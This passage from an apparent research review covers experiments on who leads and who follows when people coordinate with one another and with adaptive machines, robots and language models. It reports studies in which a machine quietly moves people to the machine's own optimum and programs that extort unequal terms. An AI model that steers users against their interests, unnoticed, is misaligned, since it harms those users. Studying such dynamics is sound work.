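The versions with equally valuable conventions isolate this problem, because agents cannot lose points in them by settling on a poor one. In Task-Relay, SyKLRBR, which trains agents through several levels of reasoning about one another, scored 87.6 with rigid partners and 8.6 with adaptive ones, while ConventionPlay scored about 83 with both. In the matching game, the widely used method Fictitious Co-Play fell from 95.2 with rigid partners to 65.9 with adaptive ones, and ConventionPlay fell from 94.4 to 85.5. A partner's flexibility can therefore lower scores when the agent is also flexible, as in the role-choice game from the section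 on shared interests when both partners yield.

Some followers avoided getting stuck. Fictitious Co-Play scored 82.7 with adaptive partners in the equal-value version of Task-Relay. When the conventions differed in value, its average score dropped to 14.5, and results varied widely between training runs. Whether a trained follower will break a deadlock seems to depend partly on chance during training.

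*NestRL*, the simulation of recipe-making teams from the first section, addresses the same problem but trains its second-level agent only with adaptive partners, whereas ConventionPlay also includes rigid ones. Training in levels produced complementary habits of waiting and taking the initiative, so the pair moved in an order that nobody had programmed. The lower-level agents stay frozen while the next level trains, which prevents the two from inventing private signals that outsiders wouldn't understand.

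### From simulated partners to people

All the partners in the ConventionPlay tests were programs, and the agent's advantage depended on how closely these partners resembled the ones it had trained with. Sriraman and colleagues also wrote some partners by hand. In the matching game, such a partner repeats a default action until it sees the one other action it is programmed to copy, then copies that action for the rest of the game. The table below shows the share of the achievable score that the agents obtained with each kind of partner when all conventions differed in value.

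| | Trained adaptive partners: best rival | Trained adaptive partners: ConventionPlay | Hand-written partners: best rival | Hand-written partners: ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching game | 64% | 81% | 49% | 51% |
| Rendezvous | 75% | 91% | 63% | 78% |
| Task-Relay | 18% | 67% | 28% | 68% |

The advantage almost disappears in the matching game but remains in the other two tasks. In the matching game, it takes several rounds to figure out a partner who will copy only one of seven other actions, and there are only 20 rounds. People may differ from the training partners far more than these programs do, and they may not keep to a tidy set of conventions when they adapt.

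Simulated agents may also use different conventions from people. Agents that train by trial and error mostly discover conventions that are easy to find by chance. When Sriraman and colleagues gave rare conventions equal weight in training, scores with an even mix of partners rose by up to 40 per cent. This reweighting works only for conventions that appeared in the simulation at least once, and people bring habits from elsewhere.

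A simulated partner also doesn't resent being tested. It loses a few points over three to six failed rounds and starts the next game with no memory of them. A person may see the same rounds as a sign that the agent is incompetent or stubborn, and the table-carrying study suggests that people lose trust in an insistent robot. If a person then refuses to switch, the agent may conclude that they can't, when they could but no longer want to. Some of the robot experiments described later use models fitted to human learners, which reduces this difference between simulated partners and people but doesn't eliminate it.

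*NestRL* cites a proof by Loftin and Oliehoek that no learning algorithm can guarantee cooperation with all adaptive partners, so designers have to assume something about how people adapt. Both *NestRL* and ConventionPlay assume that partners reason one level below the agent. *NestRL* acknowledges that people are sometimes irrational and may adapt by other processes. Its agents still achieved more than rival agents with 25 human participants, who also found them more responsive. This result supports the training method as a whole but does not separate the effect of leading from that of following.

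## Laboratory experiments between people: do leaders lead and followers follow?

A simulated follower does whatever its program computes, but a person may refuse to follow out of resentment. Economists have studied how often this happens in experiments where one participant moves first, another responds, and both are paid what they earn. The participants know the payoffs and the leader cannot take back a move, so the experiments differ from the model only in having human players.

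### Moving first in secret

Suppose the follower knows that the leader has already moved but not what the leader chose. In standard theory, this is equivalent to both players moving at the same time, because the follower has nothing to respond to. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1993) tested this in *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games*, using a game in which matching paid 6 to one player and 2 to the other, and a mismatch paid nothing. Camerer (1997) gives the choice rates in *Progress in Behavioral Game Theory*, a review of such experiments.

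| | Both move at once | Player 1 moves first, in secret |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 insists on own favourite | 62% | 88% |
| Player 2 insists on own favourite | 65% | 30% |

At these rates, the share of pairs that match rises from 46 to 65 per cent. Player 1's average payoff roughly doubles, from 1.8 to 3.8, while player 2's falls from 1.9 to 1.4. If player 2 had seen the first move and matched it, player 1 could have got 6 and player 2 at least 2, so both did worse because the move was hidden. The 30 per cent of player 2s who held out also lost money, because against a player 1 who insisted 88 per cent of the time, holding out earned 0.72 on average and giving way earned 1.76.

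Hammond (2008) offers an explanation in *Beyond Normal Form Invariance*. If the players could talk after the first move, player 1 would say "I chose my favourite, so match it", and player 2 would have good reason to believe it. Both can work out this message in advance, so player 1 does not need to send it. Another possibility is that the order of moves just draws attention to one of the two equilibria. In another version of their experiment, Cooper and colleagues gave one player the option of taking a fixed payoff instead of playing, and they attribute part of the option's effect to the way it set that player apart from the other.

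The advantage of moving first in secret also appears in larger groups. Rapoport (1997), in *Order of Play in Strategically Equivalent Games in Extensive Form*, had 45 students at the University of Haifa play in groups of five. Each asked for a share of a common pool that held 500 points on average. If the requests added up to more than the pool held, nobody got anything. The students knew their place in the order but not what the others had asked for. On average, the first player asked for 139 points and the last for 102. In an earlier study that used the same procedure but let players see the previous requests, the averages were 172 and 102. The gap between first and last was therefore about half as large when players knew only the order. When the students knew that the pool held exactly 500 points, however, the effect of a secret order was not statistically significant.

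The evidence is weaker for games in which everyone prefers the same outcome. *Timing and Virtual Observability in Ultimatum Bargaining and "Weak Link" Coordination Games* (Weber, Camerer and Knez, 2004) found that the order of secret moves affected play, "but not substantially". *Are there timing effects in coordination game experiments?* (Li, 2007) repeated the coordination part of that study with students in Shanghai. In groups of three that stayed together for ten rounds, average effort was about one level higher on a seven-level scale when players moved in a fixed order. But when nine students changed groups every round, average effort started at 3.3 and fell to about 1.2.

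Li thinks the first mover's past choices served as an example, because players in a fixed group saw everyone's choices after each round. Li also ran a test in which the players were labelled "first", "second" and "last" but all moved at once, and the labels raised effort just as much. Li's explanation cannot account for Rapoport's result, because Rapoport's students changed places in the order and never learned what the others had done. But a person and an agent who work together for months are more like the fixed group, so simply naming one of them as the leader might help, provided the other can see what the leader did last time.

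### Leading by example

Li's participants played a weakest-link game, in which the lowest effort in the group limits what everyone earns. Cartwright, Gillet and van Vugt (2013), in *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game*, used the same payoffs to test leaders whose choices the others could see before making their own. A player who chooses effort k, from 1 to 7, in a group whose lowest effort is m earns

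0.6 + 0.2m − 0.1k.

Each player earns 1.3 if everyone chooses 7 and 0.7 if everyone chooses 1. A player who chooses 7 while someone else chooses 1 earns only 0.1. Any effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, and the higher equilibria are better for everyone but riskier.

In the experiment, 108 people at the University of Kent played in groups for ten rounds at a time. In some groups of four, the computer picked a new leader at random each round. In others, whoever chose first became the leader.

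| | Leaders' average | Followers' average | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four players, no leader | – | – | 0.69 |
| Four players, random leader | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Four players, volunteer leader | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Three players, no leader | – | – | 0.87 |

Leadership helped, but groups with a leader were still far from 1.3, and having one fewer player helped more. Cartwright and colleagues attribute this mainly to the leaders. When a leader chose 7, followers chose between 5 and 6 on average, compared with about 3 in leaderless groups of four. But leaders chose 7 in only about a third of rounds, and in the first round they chose no higher than people who had no followers.

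Leaders had some reason to be cautious. A leader who chooses 1 is sure of 0.7, whereas a leader who chooses 7 needs every follower to choose at least 4 to get the same. When leaders did choose 7, their followers earned more than they did: 0.81 against 0.64 with random leaders, and 0.95 against 0.82 with volunteers. Volunteers did not set significantly better examples than random leaders, perhaps because people who believed in leading by example preferred to wait for someone else to do it.

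A leader could help a group recover after it had settled into low effort. Among groups whose lowest effort had at some point been 1, none without a leader later reached 5 or more. Of the 37 with a leader, 12 did, each time after a leader had chosen 6 or 7.

Leading one follower is much easier than leading several. A single follower earns the most by matching the leader exactly, while each follower in a group of four must also guess what the other two followers will do. Cartwright and colleagues note that pairs in earlier experiments coordinated well even without a leader. They also describe a study in which a leader read out a prepared speech encouraging high effort. The speech worked in pairs but not in groups of ten. The modest results in groups of four therefore probably understate what a leader could achieve with one partner.

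### When the follower may misread the move

Bagwell argued that even a slight chance of the follower misreading the leader's move eliminates the advantage of leading, at least if neither player randomises. Huck and Müller tested this at Humboldt University in Berlin with the following payoffs in German marks, with the leader's payoff listed first.

| | Follower: match | Follower: resist |
|---|---|---|
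| Leader: commit | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader: hold back | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The incentives are the same as in the Up-and-Down game, and a leader who visibly commits can expect 4.80 instead of 3.20.

The leaders wrote their choices on stickers inside envelopes and then drew a numbered chip from an urn of 100. Depending on the chip, the experimenters wrote either the true choice or the opposite one on the outside. The follower had to respond before opening the envelope. In the sessions without misreadings, the follower saw the leader's decision sheet. Each session of five rounds had 20 leaders and 20 followers, and a longer session had 11 of each. Nobody met the same partner twice.

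| Chance of a false report | Leaders who committed in the first round | Leaders who committed in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10%, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

A 10 per cent chance of a false report discouraged leaders from committing at first, as Bagwell's argument suggests, but most learned to commit. They could do so because followers believed the reports. In the sessions with false reports, followers matched a report of commitment in 196 of 212 cases, whereas in Bagwell's equilibrium they would have ignored it.

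The followers also had good reason to trust the reports. Matching is the better choice if the leader is more than 50 per cent likely to have committed. When one report in ten is false, a report of commitment makes this likely enough if more than 10 per cent of leaders commit. A report of holding back is worth believing if fewer than 90 per cent commit. The actual share was between these limits in every round but one. The follower in Bagwell's model ignores the report because they are already certain of the leader's choice, but people who meet a stranger are rarely that certain.

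The final rounds come close to van Damme and Hurkens's mixed equilibrium, in which leaders commit 99 per cent of the time if 1 per cent of reports are false and 90 per cent of the time if 10 per cent are. But with so few leaders, the data also fit other patterns. Oddly, commitment became no more common when the report was always true. Huck and Müller suspect that those participants got bored with such a simple game and tried something else.

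### Followers who punish

Huck and Müller chose payoffs that would keep concerns about fairness from affecting the experiment. No outcome pays both players equally, and a follower who resists a committed leader still earns half as much as the leader. In most markets, a follower can reduce the gap between their earnings. In *Stackelberg beats cournot* (2001), Huck, Müller and Normann had participants play firms that chose quantities either at the same time (a Cournot market) or one after the other (a Stackelberg market). Some participants changed partners and others kept the same partner.

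Participants who chose their quantities at the same time behaved much as the theory predicts when they changed partners, and colluded somewhat when they kept the same partner. In the Stackelberg markets, play departed considerably from the prediction. Followers often punished leaders who produced a large quantity by producing more than their own best response. Given how followers behaved, a leader would have earned much more by producing less than the predicted quantity. Huck, Müller and Normann attribute the departures to people's dislike of earning less than their partner.

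The duopoly from earlier sections shows why punishment is tempting. The price is 1 minus total output, and production costs nothing. A leader who produces 1/2 expects the follower to produce 1/4. Suppose the follower produces 1/3 instead.

| | Leader earns | Follower earns |
|---|---|---|
| Follower produces 1/4 (best response) | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| Follower produces 1/3 | 0.083 | 0.056 |

The follower loses 0.007 in profit and the leader loses 0.042, six times as much. In this game, small departures from a best response always reduce the follower's profit only slightly, because that profit is nearly flat around its peak, but each extra unit the follower produces lowers the price of everything the leader sells.

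A small change to the follower's payoff captures this behaviour. Suppose the follower subtracts from its own profit a fraction α of the amount by which the leader earns more. As long as it produces less than the leader, its best reply to the leader's quantity x is then

y = (1 − x)/2 + αx / (2(1 + α)).

The first term is the ordinary best response and the second is the punishment. If α is 0.1, the leader does best to produce about 0.46 instead of 0.5, and the follower earns 0.073 instead of 0.063. If α is 0.5, the follower responds to an output of 1/2 by producing 1/3, exactly as in the table. The leader then does best to produce 1/3, and each earns 0.111, as in simultaneous play. The follower's dislike of earning less than the leader removes the leader's entire advantage, and if the leader foresees the follower's response, the follower never has to punish.

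Total output was still higher in the Stackelberg markets than in the Cournot markets, whether or not participants changed partners. Economists count this as a gain in efficiency because a lower price helps buyers more than it hurts the firms. A person and an agent who share a task have no buyers, so only the equivalent of the firms' joint profit matters to them. In the example, leadership lowers joint profit to 0.188, and a follower who punishes the leader by producing 1/3 would lower it further, to 0.139.

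### Offers that people refuse

Economists have studied refusal most directly in the ultimatum game. A leader proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the follower refuses, neither gets anything. A follower who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, so the leader should offer almost nothing. According to Camerer, dozens of studies show that followers refuse offers of less than 20 per cent about half the time. Leaders typically offer 40 to 50 per cent.

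These offers make financial sense. Out of 100, a leader who offers 19 keeps 81 if the follower accepts, but averages only about 40 because half of followers refuse. A leader who offers 45 keeps 55 if the follower is sure to accept. Refusing an offer of 19 costs the follower 19 and the leader 81. Followers are protected because leaders expect refusals and make better offers. If a leader offers less than the follower will accept, both get nothing.

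The economist Simon Gächter and his co-authors point out that people who move first may not want to exploit their position, or may be unable to because others will resist. The dictator game separates the two reasons, because the follower must accept whatever the leader gives. Leaders in that game still give 20 to 30 per cent on average. The possibility of refusal therefore adds about 20 out of 100 to the follower's share, and the leader's generosity accounts for the rest of that share.

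Both motives seem to have influenced players in Rapoport's pool game when they could see the earlier requests. With a pool of exactly 500, the theory predicts that the first player will ask for all of it, but first players asked for 157 on average. Rapoport also reports that when little was left, last players sometimes vetoed the division by asking for far more than remained, so everyone got nothing.

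In an experiment by Blount that Camerer describes, people were more willing to accept an uneven split from a chance device than the same split from a person who gained by it. The follower thus responds partly to the intentions they infer from the leader's offer.

The effect of refusing may matter as well. In the ultimatum game, refusal makes the players equal by leaving both with nothing. In Huck and Müller's game, it costs the follower 1.60 marks and the leader 3.20, but the leader still earns twice as much as the follower. Even when followers were certain that the leader had committed, only about 10 per cent resisted. People seem more willing to give up money to make earnings equal than to reduce both players' earnings and leave the ratio unchanged, but the experiments differ in too many ways to prove that this is why so few followers resisted.

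### Which assumptions hold among people

The model's first assumption, that the follower sees the commitment, is stronger than necessary. People followed a report of the leader's move that was wrong one time in ten, and in the battle of the sexes game most gave way to the other player's move without having seen it.

None of these experiments tests the second assumption, that the leader cannot revoke the commitment, because the experimenters enforced the commitment. Once a leader had sealed an envelope or entered a number, that choice stood for the round. The results therefore do not show how people would treat a leader who only promised to act a certain way, or an agent whose developer could update it overnight.

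The third assumption, best response, holds fairly well when the follower has little to gain from refusing except revenge. It fails when the leader takes a share that the follower considers unfair and can do something about. Followers generally benefit from this failure if leaders anticipate it, but leaders do not always look that far ahead. Camerer describes a bargaining experiment in which each refusal led to another round with a smaller sum. Participants had to open boxes on a screen to see how much each round was worth. In 19 per cent of trials they never looked at the second amount, and in 10 per cent they never looked at the third. After brief training in reasoning backwards from the end, people made the offers the theory predicts.

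Small stakes are less of a problem for the findings on refusal, because experimenters in several countries have found the same pattern in ultimatum games with sums of up to two months' wages. The other experiments paid far less. Li's participants mostly earned between one and two dollars, and those at Kent earned £8.82 on average for about 45 minutes. With so little at stake, people may take more risks or try something different out of boredom.

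Most participants were students. Huck and Müller recruited the 120 people in their five-round sessions from an intermediate economics course so that they would be familiar with Nash equilibrium and backward reasoning. Other people may take longer to learn that committing is to their advantage, or may never learn it.

The hardest limitation to overcome is that the leaders were people. If followers refuse because they resent a person's greed, they may accept the same terms from a machine, as they do from a chance device, or they may resent the company that built the machine. Human leaders also give 20 or 30 per cent freely. A machine would do so only if its designers put that share into its objective or its users won it by refusing its terms.

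## Laboratory experiments between people and adaptive machines

An experimenter who replaces one of two players with a program knows exactly how that player adapts and can change only that between trials. Chasnov and colleagues used this control to test which partner ends up leading. Their participants, recruited online in 2020, moved a cursor sideways to choose a number h, while a program chose a number m, which the participants never saw. A bar showed the person's cost, and the only instruction was to keep it as small as possible.

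### The game and its possible outcomes

The human's cost is

c_H = h²/2 + 7m²/30 − hm/3 + 2h/15 − 22m/75 + 12/125,

and the machine's cost is

c_M = m²/2 + h² − hm.

The human's cost is zero at h = 0.1 and m = 0.7, and the machine's is zero at h = 0 and m = 0, so their interests partly conflict. The table gives the costs at five outcomes that theory predicts for different ways of playing. They are calculated from the two cost functions and are not averages measured in the experiments.

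| Outcome | h | m | Human's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Human leads | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Machine leads with a fixed action (not tested) | −0.16 | −0.08 | 0.108 | 0.016 |
| Each anticipates the other's reactions | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine leads with a policy | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

In this game, a person does better by following the machine than at the Nash equilibrium, but better still by leading. The machine's cost is the same when it follows as at the Nash equilibrium. The machine's optimum is the only one of the five outcomes where neither player's cost could fall without the other's rising. The lowest possible sum of the two costs is about 0.062, compared with 0.164 at the Nash equilibrium, 0.100 when the human leads and 0.096 at the machine's optimum. These totals are only a rough guide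 because the scale of each cost is arbitrary.

### A faster machine lets the person lead

In the first experiment, the machine updated its number, m, 60 times a second, moving it towards the person's number, h. Each new m was (1 − α) times the old m plus α times the current h, where α is the adaptation rate. Twenty people each played 14 trials of 40 seconds, two at each of seven rates: 0, 0.003, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. At a rate of 0 the machine stayed at −0.2, its part of the Nash equilibrium, and at a rate of 1 it copied the person immediately.

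The participants' choices shifted from the Nash equilibrium at the slowest rate to the human-led equilibrium at the fastest. At the slowest rate, their average choice differed significantly from the human-led prediction but not from the Nash prediction, and at the fastest rate the reverse was true. Another 20 people showed the same shift in a version with more complicated cost functions.

The machine's speed affects whether a person stays at the Nash equilibrium. Suppose they move the cursor from −0.2 to 0.2. If the machine stays at −0.2, the person's cost rises from 0.144 to 0.224, so they go back. If the machine follows at once, the cost falls to 0.080, so they stay at 0.2. Half a second after the move, the machine has closed about 9 per cent of the gap at a rate of 0.003, 60 per cent at 0.03 and 96 per cent at 0.1. A person who tries a new position for half a second before judging it therefore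 sees most of the machine's reaction only if the machine is fast.

People do not need to understand the machine to lead it in this way. No one had told the participants that they were leading. Chasnov and colleagues also reproduced the shift with a simulated person who nudged the cursor, waited for the machine to respond, compared the costs and moved in the better direction.

In the slowest condition, the machine led in the sense that it never moved and the person did all the adapting. But it held to the Nash action, so the condition does not test what happens when the machine leads well. Had it stayed at −0.08 instead, both players would in theory have done better, with the person's cost falling from 0.144 to 0.108.

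### When people see more

The bar showed people only their current cost. Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, tested whether the shift persists when people can also see the cost of nearby choices. They used five adaptation rates and similar games. In most of the games, the person controlled two numbers by moving the cursor sideways and up and down.

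One display showed a circle that grew as the person's cost rose. Thirty people used it in each version of the game. Their typical choice was near the Nash equilibrium when the machine adapted at a rate of 0.001, near the human-led equilibrium at 0.1, and about halfway between the two at 0.01. The person's cost fell as the machine adapted faster. The machine's cost was lowest at the middle rate, because its optimum happened to lie between the two equilibria, so a designer who cared only about the machine's cost would have chosen a moderate rate in this game.

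A separate group of 30 people used the other display, which surrounded the cursor with a grid of 49 dots. Lighter dots marked positions where the person's cost would be lower if the machine did not move. Choices still shifted from near the Nash equilibrium to near the human-led equilibrium as the machine sped up. But they were generally closer to the Nash equilibrium than with the circle, and the person's cost went up at the middle rate.

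The extra information can mislead people because it leaves out the machine's reaction. In the original game, a person at the human-led equilibrium has a cost of 0.080. A map like this would show a cost of about 0.051 at h = 0.05, but if the person moves there and the machine follows, the cost is 0.089. Isa and colleagues suggest that people rely more on the map when the machine is slow, because the map is then roughly accurate, and more on their current cost when the machine is fast.

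The size of the display's effect is uncertain. The two groups were different people, and one judged the size of a circle while the other judged a shade of grey on a map. Isa and colleagues also recorded the game 60 times a second with the circle and 24 times a second with the map. If the machine updated at the same frequencies, a given adaptation rate was two and a half times slower in real time with the map, which would itself push choices towards the Nash equilibrium. The main finding is more certain, because choices shifted with the machine's adaptation rate within each group.

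### Machines that adjust their policy

In their second and third experiments, Chasnov and colleagues had the machine commit to a policy for each 20-second trial and revise it after every pair of trials. The machine started with the policy m = h, which makes the person the leader. Each experiment had 20 new participants, who saw the same bar and received the same instruction.

In the second experiment, the machine estimated how the person reacted to it. It used the same policy in both trials of a pair, except that it added a small constant in one of them, and compared how much the person's number changed between the trials with how much its own did. It then adopted the policy that would minimise its cost function if the person kept reacting in the same way.

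Theory predicts that a person facing the policy m = h moves back 0.2 units for every unit the machine moves forward. The machine's best policy against that reaction is m = (7/6)h. But the person reacts differently to the new policy, so the machine has to estimate the reaction again. If the machine keeps repeating these steps, the multiplier on h settles at about 1.35, where each player correctly anticipates how the other reacts. Economists call this a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium.

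The machine does worse by trying to anticipate the person. Its calculated cost more than doubles, from 0.020 to 0.043, while the person's falls from 0.080 to 0.060. Each revision the machine makes would be an improvement if the person kept reacting the same way, but the revision changes how the person reacts. After ten pairs of trials, the policies no longer differed significantly from the prediction. The players' numbers had also moved towards the predicted values but remained measurably short.

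In the third experiment, the machine observed the effect on its own cost instead. It used slightly different multipliers in the two trials of each pair, compared its costs, and moved the multiplier in the direction that lowered them. The table shows the calculated outcome at three points in this process, assuming the person best-responds to each policy.

| Machine's policy | Human's reply | Human's cost | Machine's cost |
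|---|---|---|---|
| m = h | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| m = 0.7h | 0.09 | 0.093 | 0.005 |
| m = (5/11)h | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

By the end, the participants had moved from the human-led equilibrium to near the machine's optimum. The machine's cost did not differ significantly from zero, although with 20 people and a p-value of 0.07, a small difference may well have remained. The multiplier still differed measurably from 5/11. In further versions, the machine also reached its optimum when it started from a constant action and when the experimenters placed that optimum at other points.

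The machine did this without access to the person's cost function. It gained by changing which reply was best, not by leading people to choose badly, since each person found roughly the best reply to the policy in force. Nothing on the screen showed that a lower cost had been available under the earlier policy.

A person who understood the machine's method could have resisted it. Suppose the machine has reached m = (5/11)h and the person returns to 0.2 and stays there. The person's cost rises at first from 0.096 to 0.112, but the machine's cost is now lowest when it matches the person, so its method gradually moves it back towards m = h. With the step size used in the experiment, the person's cost would fall below 0.096 after about eight pairs of trials, or just over five minutes, and eventually approach 0.080. Participants had only ten pairs, so they had little time to discover this even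 if they suspected that the machine was adjusting to them.

The same kind of probing can also help the person. In *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025) gave both players the same cost to minimise but let only the person see it. In the simplest version the cost is h²/2 + m²/2, which is lowest at h = m = 0. Suppose the machine's current guess is m = 0.4.

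1. The machine holds m at 0.4, and the person settles on h = 0.
2. The machine then switches to the policy m = h + 0.4. The person now does best at h = −0.2, which brings m down to 0.2.
3. The machine takes 0.2 as its new guess and starts again, so the error halves each time.

The machine leads in terms of policies here, because it fixes its rule and the person adapts, yet the pair reaches the outcome that is best for the person. Isa and colleagues saw this from all eight starting points they tried, with ten people at each, and in three versions with more numbers to choose, with 20 people each. Their experiment differs from the third experiment of Chasnov and colleagues in whose cost function the designers told the machine to reduce.

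### People facing programmed extortion

People may object to a machine's terms when they can see how much the machine gains. Participants in the experiments above could not see this, because the screen showed only their own cost. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player knows what the other earns. Extortionate rules, described in the theory sections, respond to the last round so that their user's surplus is a fixed multiple of the partner's. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) tested such rules on 60 biology students in Germany.

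Each student played 60 rounds against one of four programs. Two were extortionate, one taking three times the student's surplus and the other one and a half times. Two were generous, bearing most of any shortfall from full cooperation. None of the programs changed its rule, so the students were the followers. They could earn the most against any program by always cooperating. Students were not told in the instructions whether their partner was a person or a computer.

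| | Extortionate programs | Generous programs |
|---|---|---|
| Students' overall cooperation rate | 34% | 68% |
| Cooperation rate in the first ten rounds | 30% | 53% |
| Cooperation rate in the last ten rounds | 40% | 76% |
| Students who never cooperated in the last ten rounds | One in three | 1 of 30 |

The extortionate programs always earned more than their partners, but the generous programs earned over 18 per cent more than the extortionate ones. A student who cooperated 10 per cent less often with the most extortionate program lost about 1.1 cents a round and reduced the program's earnings by 2.9 cents. Students facing this program earned an average of €7.65 from the game, compared with €16.78 for those facing the most generous one.

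Hilbe and colleagues interpret this as punishment, and more than half of the students reported that equality had affected their decisions. Habit may also have played a part. The students cooperated 81 per cent of the time after their partner had cooperated and 22 per cent of the time after it had defected. The extortionate programs opened with defection and never cooperated after mutual defection. The strongly generous program opened with cooperation and cooperated 36 per cent of the time after mutual defection. A student who copied the partner's last move would therefore have become stuck in mutual defection with an extortionate program, even without resenting it.

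The result reversed when people played longer and knew that their partner was a computer. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* describes an experiment with the two strongest programs and 256 students. Some students played 60 rounds and others 500, and only some were told that their partner was a computer. When students were told and played 60 rounds, the two programs scored about the same. When they were not told, generosity scored higher even over 500 rounds. Extortion scored higher only when students were told and played 500 rounds. The table shows the average points per round in that condition. The students' averages are calculated from the relationship that each rule enforces.

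| | Program | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Extortionate program | 2.94 | 1.65 |
| Generous program | 2.26 | 2.75 |

Students who knew that they faced an extortionate computer cooperated 56 per cent of the time in their first 100 rounds and 76 per cent in their last 100. Students who played just as long without being told did not show this rise, so time to learn cannot be the whole explanation. Students seem to have been more willing to accept unequal terms from a machine than from an opponent who might be a person.

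This weakens a protection that followers have in experiments between people, where leaders have to offer reasonable terms because followers refuse unfair ones. Using a household agent resembles the condition in which extortion worked, because the user knows that the agent is a machine and deals with it hundreds of times. But a user can often switch to another agent or complain to the developer, which the students could not do.

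### People who exploit cooperative machines

People may exploit a machine that offers good terms. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, found that people expected artificial agents to be as cooperative as humans but cooperated less with them. People did this only when they could gain by it, and they felt guilty about exploiting humans but not machines. The evidence came from nine experiments with four well-known games and a new one, according to a NOMIS Foundation summary.

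One of these games, the trust game, has a leader and a follower. The leader can end the game at once, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the follower, who then either gives both players 70 points or takes 100 and leaves the leader with nothing. Followers who care only about their own points take the 100, so a leader who expects this ends the game at once, and both players get 30 points instead of 70. Trusting earns the leader more than stopping, on average, only if the follower shares more than three times in seven. People who feel less obliged to share with a machine therefore give it less reason to trust them, and may eventually earn fewer points themselves as a result.

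The reluctance to share is not universal. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) compared 600 people in Japan with 604 from the earlier experiments in the United States. Each played either the trust game or a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. The Americans cooperated significantly less with artificial agents than with humans, whereas the Japanese participants cooperated equally with both and felt much the same about exploiting either. The researchers had expected to find exploitation in both countries, though possibly less of it in Japan.

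These games lasted only one round, so the machine could not respond to being exploited, whereas the generous programs in the longer experiments could. Someone who always cooperated with the strongly generous program would have averaged 3 points a round, more than the 2.75 that students earned. An agent that interacts repeatedly with the same person can therefore be generous without making exploitation profitable, although some people may still try to exploit it.

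### Language models in coordination games

The machines described so far followed short mathematical rules. A language model can also play a repeated game from a written description of the payoffs and previous rounds. As an earlier section explained, GPT-4, a 2023 model, coordinated poorly in the battle of the sexes with a partner that alternated between the two options.

According to *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, GPT-4 could predict what this partner would do next but did not act on the prediction. It coordinated better when it had to state the prediction before choosing. In the earlier version of the game, where a match gives one player 3 points and the other 2, an agent that follows an alternating partner averages 2.5 points per round, as does the partner. If the agent always chooses its favourite option instead, it averages 1.5 points and the partner averages 1.

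Unlike that scripted partner, a person might stop taking turns after a few failures and either give in for good or start insisting too, so the results do not show which of the two would end up leading.

Models from 2024 differed widely in how well they coordinated when they played this game repeatedly with one another. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 coordinated almost perfectly by the end, GPT-4o moderately well, Mistral Large less reliably, and Llama 3.1 hardly at all. Two copies of a model may share expectations that a person lacks, so their success together does not guarantee that either would coordinate with a person. Much more capable models have since replaced all of these, so the scores are a poor guide to the agents that people use in late 2026. A designer can still use the same tests to check whether a newer agent follows a person who takes turns.

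### Prescribed payoffs and short sessions

Chasnov and colleagues prescribed the cost function that people were to minimise, but paid every participant a fixed $2, however small the bar became. One participant called the task "abusable if you kept your cursor still". The close match with theory therefore shows that people can find a best response when they have accepted a simple goal, but not that they pursue a single goal so consistently at work or at home.

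Isa and colleagues name the prescribed cost as a key limitation of their work on finding the person's optimum. They propose testing the method on devices that help people walk, because people naturally try to save energy when walking and researchers can measure energy use from a person's breathing. In *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, a robot instead estimates the person's own costs while helping them. In an experiment with 20 people, the estimate for a typical participant settled after about 20 seconds. Such an estimate still depends on the designers listing the right kinds of cost. If a person also dislikes being steered, a model that includes only effort and accuracy will attribute the resulting behaviour to one of those two.

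The sessions also gave people little chance to form habits. In the first experiment of Chasnov and colleagues, which took 10 to 14 minutes, the computer sometimes swapped left and right between trials so that people could not memorise the best position. This made each trial a cleaner test of how people adapt, but it excluded the conventions that partners build up over months. A short test can also miss a difference between two designs. In the extortion experiments with people who knew that they faced a computer, the two programs earned about the same over 60 rounds, and the extortionate one earned more only in the 500-round games.

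With more time, people might get used to a machine's terms and stop resisting, as the students facing a known extortioner did, or they might work out how the machine adapts and start to lead it. They might also stop using it. The owner of a real machine can switch it off, but a participant whose cost rose from 0.080 to 0.096 could only keep moving the cursor until the trial ended.

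## Experiments with robots that lead, follow or switch roles

People who start working with a robot often do not know what it can do, so they may make sensible choices based on wrong beliefs about the payoffs. Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues (2017), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, modeled such mistakes in a leader-follower game and tested it with a real robot. Both partners receive the same payoff, but only the robot knows the true payoffs at the start. In the assistance games described earlier, the human had the private knowledge.

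The payoff table for this game has a row for each robot action. In each round, the robot chooses a row, and the person sees this choice and responds with the action that seems best to them. After both act, the person learns the true payoffs in that row with probability α, and otherwise learns nothing. Nikolaidis and colleagues call this partial adaptation because the person learns nothing about rows the robot has not played.

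### A robot that fails on purpose

In the experiment, the person and the robot clear a table. The person puts two cups in a blue bin, and the robot can put two bottles in a red one. The robot has two weaknesses the person does not know about. It does not have the location of a green bin, so it may push that bin against the blue one and knock the blue bin and its cups off the table. It also cannot lift the farther bottle when it is full of water. The person can prevent both failures by moving a bin and emptying the bottle. The shared payoff is the number of objects that end up in the bins.

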